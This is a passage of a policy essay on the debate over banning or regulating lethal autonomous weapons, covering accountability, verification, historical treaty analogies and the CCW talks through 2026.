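Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found obstacles at each stage. The machine's act is not a crime. Commanders may have had no warning, and it is unclear whether one robot's mistake should count as a warning about every robot with the same software. They can't punish a machine, and may not be able to stop one that acts faster than they can. Victims who sued for damages in the United States would face the legal immunity of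 the armed forces and, in most cases, of their contractors.

Yet Human Rights Watch conceded that one could "relatively easily" assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the purpose of accountability. Anderson and Waxman wanted it to reduce violations. Human Rights Watch did too, and thought the prospect of personal punishment would help, but it also wanted victims to see a guilty person condemned. It noted that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute the gravest breaches.

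The accountability gap is somewhat narrower than Human Rights Watch suggested, since a gunner who kills civilians through an honest mistake usually commits no war crime either. One way to close it is the British Ministry of Defence's position that legal responsibility stays with the last person to order a military activity. But in a footnote to their 2012 essay, Anderson and Waxman doubted that this would work for fast and opaque systems. They thought the law would either excuse nearly everyone who had relied on the machine's design or impose a strict liability that might never be used. Accountability would then have to depend mostly on state responsibility. The Hoover paper explains how a conscientious state can prevent violations, but says little about who would hold other states responsible for them.

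### Whether war would become too easy

Another objection is that leaders will go to war more readily if machines take the risks and fewer civilians die. Anderson and Waxman answered that anyone who withholds safer weapons for this reason is treating soldiers and civilians as hostages, keeping them in danger to restrain their leaders. They added that critics had said the same about remotely piloted drones and high-altitude bombing. They also argued that some uses of force are desirable, such as stopping an atrocity, and that safer weapons might make those easier too. They thought politics and diplomacy had far more influence on the amount of war than the weapons available.

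The hostage argument is effective against people who want war to stay dangerous, but less so against the worry that more wars would mean more deaths overall. To take invented figures, if autonomous weapons made each war 20 percent less deadly but leaders started 30 percent more wars, total deaths would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Neither side offered real figures. This worry is about results, and Anderson and Waxman wanted to judge weapons in general by their results. Critics raised the same fear about earlier weapons, so it isn't specific to autonomy, but they may have been right about those weapons too.

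### A program without a treaty

Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to set strict standards for its own weapons and persuade other countries to follow them, in place of a treaty. The government would publish its general policy and the legal reasoning behind its decisions, as it had done for landmines and cluster munitions. It couldn't publish test results without helping its enemies, but it could describe how it tests and reviews weapons, and share the results with military allies. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, published in The New Republic, they named Britain as a likely partner because its government had answered calls for a ban by saying that existing law was a strong framework.

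The Tallinn Manual offered a model for wider agreement. A NATO-sponsored center had commissioned legal experts to write this guide to how the law applies to cyber warfare, and a similar group could write one for autonomous weapons. Later, the American standards might become the basis for export controls. Anderson and Waxman knew that defense officials would resist so much openness, but argued that if Washington kept silent, others would set the standard, either by promoting a ban or by accepting hardly any limits.

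Malinowski called this "a third, and weaker, alternative" to a ban or a regulatory treaty. He doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would exchange information with NATO on how to program the laws of war into their weapons. In the January post that Wittes introduced, he added that other countries were unlikely to copy American restraints that Washington could drop at any time.

The objection about Russia and China applies only partly to the plan. The plan calls for the closest sharing among allies. For rivals, Anderson and Waxman mainly hoped that common standards would make it politically harder to build or sell unlawful weapons. But this means the plan puts the least pressure on the states that worried both sides most. Later events have supported Malinowski's point about reversibility. The White House has since ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive, which is the kind of internal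 policy Anderson and Waxman wanted to build on.

By 2014 they had moved somewhat closer to his position. With Reisner, they wrote that an international instrument was "probably needed eventually", though not a ban or a moratorium. The change was modest, since the Hoover paper had treated a regulatory treaty mostly as premature. They now proposed work at three levels.

- **International:** States would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that the weapons are not inherently illegal, and that each needs a legal review. They might also agree on what a commander must know before using one, and on design features such as a "kill switch" or minimum standards for sensors. The result could be a treaty, a protocol to the CCW (the UN convention on certain conventional weapons) or a manual that states endorse.
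- **National:** Each country would adopt its own rules on the same subjects and publish at least the general policy.
- **Industry and armed forces:** Manufacturers would get clear guidance on what to build, and armies would write operating procedures. Both would advise on the higher levels, because they know the practical problems best.

The authors wanted informal talks first because they feared that early treaty negotiations would lock states into rigid positions. They also rejected meaningful human control, a standard that many supporters of a ban favored, as a starting principle, because they wanted the rules to be "scrupulously neutral as between human or machine". *Readings*, the Lawfare post that announced the article (Anderson and Waxman 2014), presented this as a choice to judge weapons by ends and not by means. The kill switch is hard to reconcile with that neutrality, because requiring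 that a human be able to stop the machine already favors human control. The requirement could be justified as a safety measure, but so could a rule that a human must approve each attack.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has borne out part of the prediction about gradual automation. By 2025 both armies were using some small attack drones that can guide themselves over the last stretch of a flight. An operator picks the target on a screen, and the drone keeps tracking it and completes the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Anderson and Waxman had described this pressure to automate, although such a drone is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because a human selected the target. Jamming has also led designers to preserve human control. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, which radio jamming can't affect, so the operator can stay in control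 until impact.

It is harder to tell whether legal review has kept up. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the first Additional Protocol, so Article 36 requires them to review new weapons, but not to publish the results. Manufacturers and front-line workshops can modify a drone within weeks, which leaves little time for the slow review, starting at the design stage, that Anderson and Waxman had in mind.

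## Could a ban be agreed and enforced? The argument and the Geneva talks

Malinowski wanted a treaty before armies came to depend on autonomous weapons. A treaty would help only if the states able to build them joined and obeyed it, and Anderson and Waxman doubted both. In December 2012, when they published his first reply, they rejected the "rosy assumption" that a prohibition would be effective, especially with the states that worried them most. A state with an advanced robotics program gives up more by joining than a state with none. If the weapons prove decisive in battle, members also have reason to cheat and to suspect that their rivals already do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman called a preemptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

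Malinowski answered them with one of their own scenarios, in which the United States faced an enemy weapon that gave its user a large advantage but that American lawyers considered illegal. He called this the classic case for proposing a treaty, since a country that will not use a weapon anyway loses little by banning it. Malinowski admitted in January 2013, in the post that Wittes introduced, that a treaty might not win enough support and that some states might break it. But he expected that, for the foreseeable future, only the major industrialized countries would be able to mass-produce sophisticated autonomous weapons, and he thought that "even Russia and China generally respect binding regimes" on making and exporting arms.

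Later events have weakened both expectations. Ukraine now builds attack drones by the million, many of them from commercial parts, although Malinowski's point may still hold for large aircraft and warships. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile forbidden by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### The call for a moratorium

A pause would require less of governments than a permanent ban. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, recommended that states declare national moratoria on aspects of "lethal autonomous robotics" while a high-level panel worked out an international policy. He thought such weapons might be unacceptable even if they could comply with the law of armed conflict, because it might be impossible to devise adequate legal accountability and because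 robots should not have power over life and death.

In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson and Waxman credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most supporters of a ban, but thought a moratorium shared many of a ban's faults. Governments would have to specify when a highly automated weapon becomes autonomous in practice. The states with the least invested in the technology would be the most likely to join, and the most dangerous actors would defect. They also opposed giving the UN's human rights office a leading role, because they expected the states developing these weapons to take the existing law of armed conflict more seriously than rules from a human rights body.

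Defection is less of a problem for a national moratorium than for a ban, because a state can end its own pause when a rival defects. But a pause so easy to end gives rivals little reassurance. A moratorium still appealed to some opponents of a ban. Arkin, who considered a ban premature, told diplomats in 2014 that he supported a moratorium until they could agree on what they were regulating.

### Scharre and the Campaign on cheating

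In February 2014 Chatham House, a London policy institute, held a conference on autonomous military technologies. Scharre (2014), in *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference*, raised an objection that he thought the participants had neglected. Software determines whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous, so nobody can tell which it is from the outside, and states are very unlikely to release their source code. A ban would therefore rest on "trust us". If the weapons turned out to be decisive, law-abiding states would have left the advantage to the least scrupulous. Scharre suggested that a non-binding norm, or a set of best practices, might be better because it would keep all states on an equal footing.

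Conflicting accounts of one American weapon, C-RAM, illustrate how hard verification would be. Singer had said that its operators have half a second to veto its fire. Scharre wrote that it has no such mode and that a human must authorize every engagement. If specialists disagree about a weapon the United States has used openly, foreign inspectors would have a harder time with a secret one.

Scharre also explained why militaries might be tempted to use autonomous weapons. Malinowski had said a submarine hunter would work just as well if a person had to approve the torpedo, but Scharre pointed out that surfacing to ask permission could mean losing the target. Unmanned aircraft in hostile territory might need to defend themselves after losing contact with their controllers. If one country adopted such weapons, others might feel they had to follow.

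The weapons would also endanger their owners. A coding error or a hack could make every weapon of one type attack friendly troops at the same time, whereas a human who authorizes each shot provides a "natural firebreak". Two countries' automated defenses might also react to each other and start a war that neither wanted. These dangers give armies a selfish reason for restraint that doesn't depend on inspectors, but it probably wouldn't be enough to restrain a government that is losing a war.

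Scharre limited his argument to weapons aimed at vehicles, radars and other equipment. He had heard nobody at the conference defend using fully autonomous weapons against people, or object to existing defenses such as the Patriot air defense system. A narrower treaty could therefore ban only autonomous anti-personnel weapons. States would give up less military capability under such a treaty, but it would be no easier to verify.

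The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups that included Human Rights Watch, had launched in April 2013 and sent spokespeople to the conference. In *Chatham House conference*, the campaign welcomed Scharre's opposition to anti-personnel weapons but disputed much of the rest. It complained that he had presented the views of the speakers, several of them legal advocates of the weapons, as those of the audience of about 150.

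| Subject | Scharre | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Everyone agreed that humans should control the use of lethal force | Some speakers thought that weapons without meaningful human control could be lawful and useful |
| Lawful uses | Most people accepted a few, such as attacks where no civilians are present | Almost any weapon has some lawful use, but armies do not confine themselves to it |
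| Commercial technology | It will let many actors build crude autonomous weapons | States regulate industry, and can ban research intended only for such weapons |
| Accountability | A fully predictable and reliable machine would leave no gap | Autonomy makes machines harder to predict, even when they work correctly |
| Martens Clause | Some participants used it to make an ethical case | It is a legal argument too, and supports a new ban |
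| Cheating | A ban would favor states that cheat | A ban would stigmatize the weapon, even for states outside the treaty |

On cheating, the Campaign objected that Scharre's equal footing meant everyone could have the weapons. It relied instead on reputation, arguing that a government that uses a weapon most of the world has outlawed looks bad even if it never signed the treaty, and that its allies may refuse to help. The Campaign cited the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) and wrote that major powers had not used antipersonnel landmines in years. One of the Campaign's spokespeople, Jody Williams, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the movement behind that treaty.

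But stigma depends on someone noticing the violation. Anyone who finds a mine in a field can see what it is, while a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Captured weapons and leaks would expose some violations, and a large program involves too many engineers and soldiers to stay entirely secret. Verification would therefore not rest entirely on trust, but it would be much weaker than for mines.

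### Lasers, mines and chemical weapons

Malinowski cited the ban on blinding lasers to answer the objection that autonomous weapons share their technology with harmless civilian products. States agreed to the ban in 1995, before these lasers had become an ordinary weapon of war. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and the ban has largely held. This shows that a treaty can prohibit one use of a widely available technology. But armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers, and autonomy could be worth far more to them.

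Landmines were more useful, and the treaty banning them has a mixed record. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and for years several powers that refused to join made little use of mines. But Russia, which is not a member, laid them widely in Ukraine after its full-scale invasion in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension or let a withdrawal take effect during a war.

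About 160 states remain in the treaty, so the stigma hasn't disappeared. But it failed to restrain Russia, and it weakened among Russia's neighbors once they felt threatened. The five departing states left openly, with the required six months' notice, rather than cheating as Scharre feared. If the banned weapon were hidden in software, a frightened government could instead stay in the treaty and secretly break it.

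Anderson and Waxman used Syria as their example, writing in December 2012 that the Chemical Weapons Convention had not stopped Assad from building his chemical weapons stockpile and was probably not what kept him from using it. Syria had not yet joined the convention, so its stockpile was not evidence that members cheat. But it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war.

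In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, then negotiated a deal with Russia, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October. International inspectors then oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared. Yet investigators later concluded that government forces had used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine in several other attacks.

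This history mostly supports what Anderson and Waxman wrote at the time, that only "a strong combination of power and principles" would stop Assad. The treaty did not deter him by itself, and he broke it after joining. But it supplied the inspectors and rules through which a military threat led to the removal of most of his chemical arsenal. Inspectors could count containers and find traces of sarin in soil and blood, but nobody has a comparable method for determining whether a weapon chose its own target.

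### The Geneva meetings of 2014 to 2016

The laser ban is a protocol to the CCW, the UN weapons convention, and governments took autonomous weapons to the same forum. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They still agreed, on 15 November 2013, to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2014), the Campaign's coordinator, called this a rare consensus on a new subject. The agreement committed members to little, because the mandate was only to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised.

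The debate's main figures went to Geneva. Waxman spoke on law and Scharre on technology, and Arkin and Sharkey debated each other. Two more informal meetings followed, and support for a ban grew slowly.

| Meeting | States present | States that had called for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 86 or 87 (the Campaign gave both figures) | 5 |
| April 2015 | About 90 | 7 |
| April 2016 | 94 | 14 |
| December 2016 (review conference) | 89 | 19 |

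The first five states to call for a ban were Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. None of them was a leading developer of military robots, which fits Anderson and Waxman's prediction about who would sign up. No government at the 2014 meeting said openly that it was developing fully autonomous weapons, but Wareham noted that Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their possible benefits.

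A larger group, including Britain, France and Germany, agreed on the importance of "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions. The United States preferred its own directive's phrase, "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and applied it to the whole process of developing and using a weapon. The two phrases are equally vague about how much human involvement is enough, as Scharre had observed after the London conference. But they refer to different stages, since a commander can exercise judgment beforehand without controlling each attack.

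The delegations also disagreed about definitions. France defined an autonomous weapon as one that had no human supervision, behaved unpredictably and adapted to its surroundings. That definition excluded existing automated weapons and covered only a future kind that few armies would want. When others spoke of machines making decisions, the American delegation replied that weapons only match what they sense against criteria that humans have set. It saw "no clean dividing lines" between existing weapons and future ones.

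Anderson asked in a 2016 law journal article why governments were in such a hurry to regulate autonomous weapons, which were still mostly hypothetical, when cyber weapons were already in use. Supporters of a preemptive ban could answer that states give up a weapon most easily before they rely on it. A UN expert group had also agreed on voluntary norms for cyber weapons in 2015, so governments had not ignored them. Anderson's comparison is stronger on verification, because hostile code is at least as easy to hide as targeting code. Anyone who thinks a ban on cyber weapons would be unenforceable needs to explain why a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced.

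At the review conference in December 2016, the CCW's members decided to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which the Campaign had been asking for since 2014. The chair of the informal meetings had written a nonbinding report on his own responsibility. The new group would be a formal body in which governments had to agree on conclusions and recommendations. It first met in November 2017, after the CCW had cancelled an earlier session because of unpaid dues.

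### Where the talks stand

In 2023 the members instructed the group to draft, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, had endorsed the resulting text as a basis for negotiations by September 2026. The organization, which monitors states' positions, also counted 130 states that favored a legally binding instrument in general. That is many more than the 19 that supported a ban in 2016, but a binding instrument need not be a complete ban.

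The group finished its work on 5 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the outcome as an agreed text defining the weapons and a first step toward possible treaty talks. Supporters of a treaty thought Russia and the United States had badly weakened the text.

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, and another passed a year later by 166 to three. In the autumn of 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported a similar majority. These resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without giving up any weapon.

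The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on binding rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to begin before the end of the year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates continued informally. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

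*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which favors a treaty, but the account is detailed and matches other reports on the result.

1. Early in the week, a majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main terms in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
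3. During Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

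The final decision instructs a group of experts to develop an instrument by consensus and report back in 2028, but does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the decision "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

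ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists who say that armies have already, in a few cases, used drones that can strike targets independently.

Major military powers resisted, as the sceptics predicted, but the consensus rule made their resistance decisive. A majority can get around that rule by writing a treaty outside the CCW. Governments did so for landmines in 1997, after the CCW had produced only restrictions, and again for cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold concluded that states seeking binding rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. They would not need Russian or American consent, but would probably have to begin without either country and hope that stigma influenced both. Within the CCW, any member can still block a binding instrument in 2028.
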